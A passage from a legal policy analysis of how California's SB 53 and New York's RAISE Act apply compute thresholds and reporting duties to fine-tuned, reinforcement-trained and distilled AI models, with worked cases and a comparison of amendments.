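The group had added material on derivatives after receiving more than 60 comments on its March draft. One comment, Arnold and Bernardo's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), described derivatives and distilled models as a "meaningful obstacle" for compute thresholds, since two models can perform similarly after very different amounts of training. They suggested that the law can usually regulate just one of a set of similar models if covering the others would only duplicate paperwork, but that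 rules meant to prevent particular uses or risks may have to cover derivatives and distilled models to work. By that standard, SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information, had less need to cover every modified copy than SB 1047, which tried to prevent harm directly.

### How the definition changed between July and September

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. By July 8, the bill placed duties on a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The definition did not mention later training, so a company could have argued that only the initial run counted.

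Amendments dated July 16 added the sentence on cumulative compute to the bill. Under the new wording, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the count "shall include computing for the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications "to a preceding foundation model". The next printed version of the bill followed on July 17, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025).

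The July sentence did not specify who had to make the modifications. Under a literal reading, a company that spent $100 fine-tuning someone else's very large model could have met the compute test by counting the original training run along with its own. The committee added a second test at the same time, so the company would also have needed annual revenue above $100 million.

The committee presented the revenue test as a response to the working group's warning about relying on compute alone. But the group had also cautioned against thresholds based on general facts about a company, because small companies can build very influential models. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The revenue test protects small businesses, but it is unrelated to how dangerous a model is or how much a company has changed it.

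The California Legislature's floor analysis of the September 2 version, *SB 53* (2025), still refers to large developers, which by then meant those with revenue above $500 million. Three days later the drafters replaced that term with separate definitions of a "frontier model" and a "frontier developer". Between July and the final text, they also changed the sentence on cumulative compute so that it counted modifications "the developer applies". According to LexBlog, the bill passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8.

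### Two definitions that are hard to fit together

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The preceding model can be any size, whereas under SB 1047 fine-tuning could create a new covered model only if it started from a covered one. The law does not define "material modifications". Because the threshold measures computing power, giving a model a web browser or a memory would presumably add nothing to the total.

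To be a frontier developer, a person must have trained, or started to train, a frontier model for which the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold.

Suppose company B fine-tunes company A's model. The definition of a frontier model refers to "the original training run" without specifying whose run it was. B has modified a preceding foundation model, so its total seems to include the computing power used in A's training (the cumulative reading). But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power B itself has used, which excludes A's run (the own-compute reading).

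A lawyer defending the cumulative reading could reconcile the two definitions. The second refers to the "technical specifications" in the first, which arguably include the rule that counts the original training run. The words about what a person has used or intends to use could then address timing, covering a company that has begun a large training run but not finished it.

This argument is possible but strained. In ordinary English, someone who downloads a file of weights has not used the computing power that produced them. The words "initiated the training of" already cover most unfinished runs, so the timing argument makes the clause nearly redundant. On the own-compute reading, both sentences have a clear purpose, since one determines which models are frontier models and the other limits the duties to companies that did a frontier-sized amount of training themselves.

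The drafting history also favours the own-compute reading. The July sentence counted computing power without mentioning who used it, and the drafters then added "the developer applies" in one definition and "the person has used" in the other. The second phrase would be hard to explain if they wanted a fine-tuner to count everyone's compute. In its findings, the legislature mentioned wanting to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In a floor analysis of the September 5 text, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), Wiener said the bill applied only to companies that had trained a model with 10^26 operations and were spending hundreds of millions of dollars. He had said the same in July, before the wording changed, so his statement is evidence of the bill's general aim but not of the new clause's meaning.

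A cumulative count also poses a practical problem, because B has to know how much compute A used. SB 1047's drafters saw this problem with their 25 percent test and required original developers to give fine-tuners enough information to apply the test. SB 53 has no such duty, and it doesn't require developers to publish their training compute. A fine-tuner could easily be unable to find out whether it was a frontier developer.

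### Four cases

The table applies both readings to four invented cases. "Covered" means that the company is a frontier developer because of the training described.

| Case | Total operations | Cumulative reading | Own-compute reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A trains a model with 7 × 10^25 and adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | A covered | A covered |
| 2. A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 and B adds 10^22 | Just over 2 × 10^26 | A and B covered | Only A covered |
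| 3. A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 and B adds 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Only B covered | Nobody covered |
| 4. B adds 1.2 × 10^26 to A's model | More than 1.2 × 10^26 | B covered | B covered |

The sentence on later training is least controversial in the first case. Without it, A could have avoided coverage by keeping its initial run below the threshold and doing the rest of the training as reinforcement learning. When A became a frontier developer depends on its plans. If A meant to do both stages from the beginning, it was covered when training started, because it intended to use more than 10^26 operations. If it released the first version and only later decided to continue training, that version needed no report.

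B's work in the second case costs about $10,000 and accounts for 0.005 percent of the total, but B would still be a frontier developer on the cumulative reading. If its revenue were below $500 million, it would have to publish some basic facts about its version and report serious incidents to the state, which is not a heavy burden. A retailer or bank with revenue above $500 million would need a full safety framework and catastrophic risk assessments for a model it had adapted to answer customers' questions.

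The own-compute reading avoids that result but leaves a gap in the third case. B has spent about $30 million and produced a frontier model, at least if the original run counts no matter who carried it out, yet neither company has to publish anything about the model. If A had done all the training itself, the law would have covered A, even if the model were identical.

Companies could exploit this gap. The definition of a large frontier developer adds together the revenue of affiliated companies, but the definition of a frontier developer does not add together their compute. A corporate group could therefore have one subsidiary do the initial training and another do the reinforcement learning. A court would probably look for a way around such an arrangement, perhaps by finding that the parent company had done all the training. SB 1047 would have made it easier for a court to do so, because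 it treated people who acted in concert as a single person.

In the fourth case, B has passed the threshold on its own, so the size of A's model makes no difference to B's duties. B would owe the same duties as a company that had used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model from scratch. A is covered only if it trained a frontier model itself.

Even the cumulative reading can undercount compute when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, B adds 3 × 10^25, and C adds another 2 × 10^25 to B's version. The total is 1.1 × 10^26. But the statute counts only the original run and the modifications that "the developer" applies. If C is the developer, those come to 8 × 10^25, which leaves out B's share. The drafters can hardly have intended this, and a court might read "the developer" to include each company in the chain, but the wording does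 not clearly include them all.

### What lawyers and other commentators have made of it

Most law-firm summaries do not address the conflict. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the threshold includes the original run and later modifications "applied to the model", without mentioning who applies them. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) and ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law* describe the count in much the same way, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it "cumulative compute". These summaries accurately describe how to decide whether a model is a frontier model, but they give little help to a fine-tuner who wants to know whether it is a frontier developer. LexBlog comes closest to applying the cumulative count to the developer, by defining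 a frontier developer by the compute used in a model's "overall development and modification process".

Justin Curl, a Harvard law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, asked in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025) whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model should count the base model's compute toward the threshold. He answered that the statute "seems to say yes". This worried him because it might make a frontier developer of a company like Airbnb, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. But he also worried that excluding the base model's compute would let companies offer products with near-frontier abilities and face little oversight because someone else had done the expensive training.

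Both of Curl's concerns are reasonable, but his reading of the statute is weaker. He did not discuss the clause about what the person has used, which is the main obstacle to the cumulative reading. He also quoted the threshold as covering "pre-training", a word that does not appear in the enacted definition.

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written shortly before the bill's final passage, took the opposite view. It quoted the clause that Curl passed over and added its own explanation that the person who trained the model, "not someone else", must have used 10^26 operations. It concluded that companies that fine-tune other people's models have no obligations, and predicted that large companies would commonly license a base model and customise it. A reader disagreed in the comments, citing the sentence about the original training run and asking why a fine-tuner should not have to count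 that run.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 11 analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), repeated the definition of a frontier developer almost word for word, but its summary left out the sentence under which fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the threshold. The omission suggests that the committee did not see that sentence as a way to regulate fine-tuners, though a summary is weak evidence of what a statute means.

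On balance, the better reading of SB 53 is that a company counts only its own compute toward the threshold. A company near the threshold still has reason to be cautious, and the simplest precaution for a small fine-tuner is to publish the basic report anyway.

### A transparency report in place of responsibility for derivatives

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's covered model derivative. It does not require original developers to take reasonable care that modified copies are safe, or forbid them to release a dangerous model. The law firm Latham & Watkins contrasted the two measures on this point in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, writing that SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability" on developers.

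In its place the statute has a publication duty. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model, or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The basic report covers the following:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the release date, the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces;
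- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. Either kind of developer can put this information in a model card or a similar document.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing weights and selling access over the internet therefore both count. Giving a model to outside testers does not count if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer that heavily modifies a model but uses it only internally doesn't need a transparency report, although a large developer must still send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use.

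### What counts as "substantially modified"

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its published framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The statute does not define the phrase, so one company might use a percentage of added compute, another a rise in scores on tests of dangerous abilities, and a third any change to the safeguards.

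This approach has some merit, because a developer can write a criterion that covers fine-tuning runs too small for a compute test to catch, such as one that removes a model's refusals. The published criterion also has some force, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework requires a new report whenever scores on a biology test rise by 10 points, the developer cannot simply skip one.

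The weakness is that the regulated company chooses the criterion for which changes count as substantial. It could set a high bar, or compare each version only with the previous one. Twenty small updates might then add up to a very different model without any of them counting as substantial. The company can also rewrite its criterion, though if this materially changes its framework, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

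A lax criterion might not fully protect a company, however. The duty to report depends on whether a version is "substantially modified", and the statute does not make the developer's opinion decisive. The Attorney General could argue that a release with major new abilities meets the ordinary meaning of those words, regardless of the company's framework. The company would reply that the legislature asked developers to define the boundary themselves. A court would probably give considerable weight to a reasonable published criterion and much less to an evasive one.

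A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has the same duty to report on substantially modified versions, but it does not need a framework. It must decide which modifications are substantial but does not have to publish its reasoning, so outsiders would find it harder to notice a missing report.

The phrase is also separate from "material modifications" in the definition of a frontier model. All compute a developer uses for material modifications counts toward the 10^26 threshold, even if the resulting version is not different enough to need its own report.

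### When a stranger modifies the weights

*More on SB 53* warned that the reporting duty might bind an original developer whenever an unrelated person altered its model, even without the developer's knowledge. The legislature did not add the sentence the article proposed to rule this out, but the existing wording probably achieves the same result. The duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a model. If A publishes its weights and B uploads a modified copy to a download site, B has deployed that copy and A has not.

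The answer could differ if A ran the download site or offered B's version to customers through its own cloud service. A would then be making a modified version of its own frontier model available to third parties. If the changes were substantial, A would have good reason to publish a report.

Modified copies can still affect what A has to do before release. The statute defines catastrophic risk by the foreseeable results of a developer's own conduct. That conduct includes deploying a model, and deployment includes making the model available for modification. A large developer that publishes weights should therefore consider what people could foreseeably do with modified copies when it assesses catastrophic risk. The law does not specify how, and the Assembly committee explained that developers only have to describe whether and how they assess and manage these risks. A could therefore probably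 comply by disclosing that it does not test copies with the refusals removed.

As a frontier developer, A must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, though there is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose A publishes weights and assures the public that the model is safe because it refuses to help with biological weapons. Researchers have removed such refusals cheaply, so that assurance could be misleading if A doesn't mention modified copies.

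A may also have to report incidents involving modified copies of its model. A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify a suitable authority within 24 hours. SB 1047 had limited incident reports to derivatives under the developer's control, but SB 53 has no such limit. If a lightly modified copy of A's model helped someone release a biological weapon, A would very likely have to report it once it found out. It is less clear how much a stranger can change the model before an incident no longer pertains to A's model.

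This duty will seldom apply because the definition of an incident is narrow. In the earlier example, a stranger spends $100 removing a model's refusals and then causes $800 million of damage to electricity companies. That is below SB 53's property-damage threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than $1 billion from a single incident. SB 53 also covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a person directed the attack. A would therefore have nothing to report. SB 1047 would have let the state sue A for releasing the model carelessly, but under SB 53 any claim over the damage would have to rest on other law, such as ordinary negligence.

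If the law is read to count only a developer's own compute, a stranger who removes a frontier model's safeguards for $100 and publishes the result would normally have no duties under it either. That person is not a frontier developer and does not have to write a report, assess the risks or notify the state of an incident. Almost all the information the law produces about modified models will therefore come from companies that modify their own.

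### A penalty of up to $1 million

The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and the Attorney General enforces it, as WilmerHale explains. In July the committee had proposed up to $10 million for repeated violations that a developer knew about and that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, but the September amendments reduced the maximum to its current level.

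Unlike SB 1047's penalties, SB 53's do not rise with the cost of training. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that failed to report on a substantially modified version would risk a fine of less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. Several violations could cost more, and a public lawsuit would embarrass a company that advertises its commitment to safety. Still, a company eager to release a model quickly might accept the fine.

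### The Department of Technology's review

Until September, the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. The September 5 text gave the California Department of Technology a weaker role. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department must assess recent developments and recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." Curl wrote that the Department could update the definition itself, but under the statute only the legislature can do that.

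Arnold and Bernardo had urged the working group to make regular updating a central part of any law, because they expected a fixed threshold to eventually cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. They also acknowledged the fear that an agency might extend a law well beyond its original purpose. The final arrangement largely removes that danger, but even a small correction requires a new bill.

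The Department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and hear from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It should also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer find out before training whether the law will apply. These last criteria support an explicit rule that counts only a developer's own compute, since a developer knows how much compute it plans to use but may never learn how much went into a model it downloaded.

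However, an explicit own-compute rule would confirm the gap in the third case. Curl proposed keeping a cumulative count but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google and Microsoft and exclude Airbnb. This would replace one uncertainty with another, because many companies in other industries now have large AI teams, and the statute would need a test for when such a team becomes a substantial business.

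A minimum for the modifier's own compute would be easier to apply. The legislature could count all the compute in a model but place duties on a modifier only if it had itself used at least, for example, SB 1047's figure of 3 × 10^25 operations. B would then have no duties in the second case, where it added 10^22 operations, but would be responsible in the third. B would still need to know roughly how much compute A had used, but a company about to spend $30 million modifying someone else's model is in a good position to ask.

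None of these counts would include distillation. Curl suggested that the Department might need to count the teacher model's compute, since a developer could otherwise train a large model privately and release only a small student model with similar abilities. He acknowledged that this compute would be hard to trace. Because New York has adopted the same definitions, amending them in only one state would leave developers with two different tests.

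## New York's RAISE Act, from distilled models to California's definition, 2025 to 2026

The RAISE Act that Hochul signed on December 19, 2025 used different definitions from California's. It covered distilled models as well as very large ones, and it banned companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and they removed both provisions in March 2026.

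Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on March 5, 2025 (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a matching Senate bill on March 27. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that legislators revised the legislation twice before both houses passed it on June 12.

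### How the signed act covered distilled models

The text that Hochul signed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), gave two ways for a model to become a frontier model:

- someone trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million;
- someone made it by distilling a model that had passed that first test, at a compute cost above $5 million.

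Distillation needed its own rule because it copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. A law can cover a fine-tuned model by counting the compute used to train the original model or by treating the fine-tuned model as a copy. Neither method works for a distilled model, which may come close to the original's abilities after a training run far below 10^26 operations. Distillation would also be harder to prove. Comparing weights can help show that one model is a modified copy of another, but the state would probably need training records or the original model's logs to show that a model was distilled.

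The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model (the teacher), or its output, to train a smaller one (the student) with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Each part of this definition was open to dispute. Supervised learning trains a model to reproduce given answers, so the definition might not have covered a student trained by reinforcement learning, with the teacher scoring its attempts. The student had to be smaller than the teacher, but companies often keep the size of a private model secret. A student that matched its teacher only in chemistry might not have had "similar" capabilities, even if the teacher was dangerous because of its chemistry capabilities. The teacher also had to have met the $100 million test, so the clause did not cover a model distilled from another student.

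The act's $5 million minimum exempted most cheap distillation. At the rule-of-thumb price, $5 million pays for 5 × 10^24 operations, which is a twentieth of the main threshold but still a big project. Training an open-weight model with 30 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of a teacher model's answers takes only 1.8 × 10^21 operations by the usual formula, and costs about $1,800. The cost of the open-weight model's earlier training, or of buying the teacher's answers, would probably not have counted, because the act priced only the compute used in "the final training run".

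### What changed between the printed versions

The distillation clause was in the bill from the start, but the first Senate print set no minimum cost for it. The $5 million figure was instead in the definition of a "large developer", the person subject to the bill's duties. The second print changed neither the clause nor the definition, and the final print moved the figure into the distillation clause.

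| Version | Distilled models covered | Who owed the main duties | Maximum penalty, first and later violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First print, March 2025 | At any cost | Developer with one frontier model above $5 million and over $100 million spent in total | 5%, then 15% of total compute cost |
| Second print | At any cost | The same | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Signed text, December 2025 | Above $5 million | Developer with one frontier model and over $100 million spent in total | $10 million, then $30 million |
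| Amended act, March 2026 | Only if they pass the general 10^26 test | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The move mostly affected the biggest companies. Under the first two prints, a large developer owed the full set of duties for every student model it distilled from a frontier model, including one that cost $1,800. The signed text limited those duties to student models that cost more than $5 million.

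Later accounts sometimes mix up the bill's versions. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, attributes the $5 million developer test, a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protections to the original law. All three were in earlier prints of the bill, but legislators removed them before it passed.

None of the 2025 versions of the bill mentions fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The words "trained using" could have included later training, but the signed text's cost test made that uncertain. If a company had used 7 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, it could have argued that "the final training run" was only the second stage, which cost about $40 million. A court might well have held that the phrase excluded only experiments and abandoned attempts, in which case the full $110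 million would have counted.

### A $6 million student with no responsible developer

Suppose company A trains a frontier model for $120 million and start-up B distils it for $6 million. B's student model costs more than $5 million, so under the signed act it is a frontier model. But B has spent only $6 million on frontier models, short of the $100 million that would make it a large developer, so the act would not have required B to test the student, publish a safety protocol or report an incident. B could have made 16 such students for $96 million before the seventeenth brought it under the law.

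If A had made the same student, it would have owed every duty, because it was already a large developer. The distillation clause therefore mainly affected companies that distilled their own models. It blocked the tactic that worried Curl in California, in which a company keeps a huge model private and releases only a small student.

The clause would also have affected A in the first case. A's safety protocol had to describe how it tested whether people could use its model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. B's student was a frontier model, so before deploying its own model, A should have considered whether strangers might distill it. A could watch for customers who collected answers in bulk if it sold access over the internet, but could do very little to prevent distillation if it published the weights.

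A could pass its responsibility to someone else only by transferring full intellectual property rights in the model and keeping none. An ordinary open-weight licence doesn't do that, so B would not have become responsible for A's model by downloading it.

### Harm caused by an intervening human actor

The signed act had no category like SB 1047's covered model derivative. Instead, it dealt with modified copies through the original developer's duties. A large developer had to test whether people could dangerously misuse or modify its model, and had to put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

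Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a crime that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. The developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. SB 1047 used the same phrase and left it undefined. New York added a test for harm that another person inflicted, which did not count unless it met three conditions:

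1. the developer's activities were "a substantial factor" in bringing it about;
2. the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities;
3. the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced it through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

The state had much less to prove under the first two prints, which required only that the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict the harm.

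Suppose A publishes its weights, a stranger spends $100 removing the refusals, and the modified copy helps him make a biological weapon that kills 150 people. Under the earlier wording, the state would have had a good case once it showed that the model gave him real help. Under the signed wording, A could concede that point and still win by arguing that mass murder was only a possible result of the release, not a probable one, even though it knew somebody would remove the refusals. If A's own tests had shown that a model without refusals could guide a novice through making such a weapon, and A expected thousands of downloads, the state would use those facts to argue that the result was probable.

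The third condition would have caused the most trouble. A could cite research in which no safeguard reliably withstood fine-tuning and argue that no other design would have helped. The state would reply that keeping the weights private is a security measure. If a court accepted that reply, the state could easily meet the condition for any open-weight release; otherwise, it could seldom meet it.

The three conditions were part of the definition of critical harm, so they also narrowed the ban on deployment. A developer could have released a model even if it expected some misuse, as long as the misuse was not a probable consequence. SB 1047's supporters disagreed about whether "materially enabled" required a but-for cause or only a significant contribution. New York's first condition was closer to requiring a significant contribution, but the foreseeability condition made its test harder for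 the state to meet overall.

### The amendment of March 27, 2026

Hochul opened negotiations with a text that copied SB 53 almost word for word, as City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported. The sponsors would not accept it unchanged, and the two sides agreed to keep California's text as the base and strengthen parts of it. Legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026 and finished passing it on March 11, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

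The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the entire original article. It dropped the distillation clause, the $100 million cost test and the ban on deployment. Going by the text, the original act took effect on March 19, 90 days after Hochul signed it, and was in force for eight days before the amendment postponed everything to January 1, 2027.

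The RAISE Act now uses California's definition of a frontier model. As Cooley points out, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can now push a model over the threshold of 10^26 operations even if its initial training did not. This settles the argument over the $40 million of reinforcement learning. A distilled model is a frontier model only if its own training exceeds the threshold.

New York also adopted California's unclear wording on whether a fine-tuner must count the compute that someone else used. The original act was clearer on this point. A large developer had to have spent $100 million itself, so a bank that spent $10,000 adapting another company's model would not have qualified. The bank probably has no duties under the amended act either, but that conclusion relies on the better reading of a disputed sentence.

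The revenue test has the opposite effect on start-ups. A company that had spent $300 million on frontier models and earned $20 million a year would have been a large developer under the original act. Under the amended act, it would owe only the basic transparency report and incident reports, and the civil penalties clause applies only to large frontier developers. City & State reported that Bores and Gounardes had wanted to keep the compute-cost test for this reason. Many AI companies raise billions from investors with little or no revenue, and developers in China also tend to earn less.

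The RAISE Act no longer includes the three conditions on intervening human actors. Its definition of catastrophic risk now depends on whether a developer's conduct "will materially contribute" to the harm, and it excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Dropping the conditions adds little legal risk for developers, because the state can no longer penalise a release for being too dangerous. Causation now mainly affects what a company must assess and report.

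A developer may still argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield say Hochul secured this provision to soften the act's liability, but the bill the legislature passed in June already had nearly the same sentence.

New York requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it, while California allows 15 days. An original developer may know about a modified copy only from news reports, but those could be enough to start the 72-hour period. Critical safety incidents include unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. If A's licence forbids removing safeguards and someone dies because a stranger removed them, A may have to report the incident.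 If the licence allows any modification, A could argue that the change was authorised.

### Reasons for the rewrite

In her signing memo, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of terms such as "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk", but a less convincing reason to drop the distillation clause, which had a dollar figure and an imperfect definition. City & State lists the compute-cost test and the release ban among the sponsors' losses, but not distillation. New York seems to have dropped the clause because California's text had no equivalent, rather than because anyone had argued successfully against it.

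Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". The bill's sponsors had complained in the New York State Senate's announcement that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. Gounardes still called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

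Their claim holds for reporting, repeat penalties and the new regulator. But on modified models the final act is weaker than the one they passed, because New York gave up both its rule on distillation and its power to stop a dangerous release. Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 to make up for some of these losses. The bill, listed in Legilist's *S 10456* (2026), would have the state set minimum standards for large developers' safety frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. It went to a Senate committee.

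### What the new office can add

New York's regulator is DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), an office in the Department of Financial Services. In September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened registration for large frontier developers on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes. A large developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

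New York's amended act lets the office adopt rules to implement the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that its legislature change the law. The New York office could issue a rule on how a fine-tuner should count compute, as long as the rule was consistent with the statute's wording. It could also ask frontier developers to disclose how much compute they used, or whether they had trained a smaller model on a frontier model's answers. Those disclosures would recover some of the information lost when the distillation clause was removed.

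The office could not restore the clause by rule, because the act does not cover a company that has never trained a frontier model, and a rule cannot extend the act to one. From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report that includes any changes to the law it recommends, so it could propose that change there.

Hochul has also said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", Spangler reported. A rule requiring one would go well beyond reporting requirements and would probably need new legislation. It also could not apply to downloaded copies, which SB 1047's shutdown duty excluded.

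### Federal moves against both states' laws

Hochul signed the original act eight days after President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). The order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and set up a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override one. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and Cooley advised companies that the California and New York laws would stand until Congress or the courts acted.

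Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), republished by Mondaq, sets out two constitutional arguments the federal government might use against the act. The first is that the act compels speech by forcing developers to adopt and publish safety standards chosen by a state. The second relies on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits how far a state may burden trade with other states. The government would argue that a company has to manage a model the same way worldwide, so New York's rules in effect bind it everywhere.

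Both arguments could also apply to SB 53, because it requires nearly the same publications. The speech argument is stronger against the transparency reports on new and substantially modified models than against the confidential incident reports, which resemble reports that many regulated industries already send to governments. New York's act has a severability clause, so a court could strike down the transparency report requirement and leave the incident report requirement in place.

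The amendment probably weakened the commerce argument. Keeping New York's distillation clause and cost test would have required developers to classify each model twice under different rules. With a shared definition, they make one calculation for both states, although the reporting deadlines still differ. The White House has not accepted that this is enough. An official told Spangler in September that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy", while Hochul called the president's approach an "abdication of responsibility".

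An act of Congress would be the greater threat because it could override both laws at once. If it overrode only state rules written for AI, people harmed by a modified copy could still sue the original developer for negligence, but if it also overrode ordinary state liability law, they might have no claim against the developer.

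## How the tests apply to models built from other models, 2025 to 2026

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act give the same results for four real models that companies built from earlier ones. Every version of the tests covers Grok 4, which xAI trained from start to finish. None covers the other three, although Cursor's Composer models rival the best from Anthropic and OpenAI at programming. The dispute over whose compute counts does not change these results, because the companies that modified someone else's model started from one trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

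Companies rarely publish their total compute, so most of the figures are estimates. Where only a dollar cost is available, this section converts it to compute using the rule of thumb that $1 buys 10^18 operations.

### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the model cost about $490 million to train, as The Verge reported, which converts to 4.9 × 10^26 operations. The price could be wrong by a factor of four without bringing the total below 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

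The split between initial training and reinforcement learning is less certain. In a chart xAI showed at the launch, the two look about equal, which would put each at roughly 2.5 × 10^26. xAI may have started from the same base as Grok 3. In a data disclosure published with its safety framework, xAI (2025) gives September 2024 as the approximate start of training for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1, but does not say whether they share a base.

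If they do, and the base alone took more than 10^26 operations, every general-purpose model that xAI builds on it is a frontier model under SB 53, however little training xAI adds. A later version then needs its own transparency report only if xAI has "substantially modified" the earlier one.

xAI owes the fuller duties, including publishing a safety framework, only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It has published a framework that it says complies with SB 53, so it apparently considers itself a large frontier developer, or at least did not want to dispute that it is one.

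### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor makes a programming tool and trains its own models for it. Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor continued the pre-training on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated programming sessions. Moonshot confirmed the arrangement and called it an authorised commercial partnership in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

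The extra training raised the model's score on Cursor's own programming test from 36.0 to 61.3. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, where Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor tested it and 73.0 when Moonshot did, and Composer 2 scored 73.7.

An unsigned Synopticon Research analysis estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 8.8 × 10^24 operations and cost about $8.8 million. The model uses 32 billion weights for each token, so the usual formula would give 46 trillion training tokens, close to the 45 trillion that Thinking Machines used for Inkling. Cursor's Aman Sanger described the added training as "a 4× scale-up". That would put Cursor's added training at about $26 million if the finished model used four times the base's compute in total, or about $35 million if Cursor added four times the base's compute.

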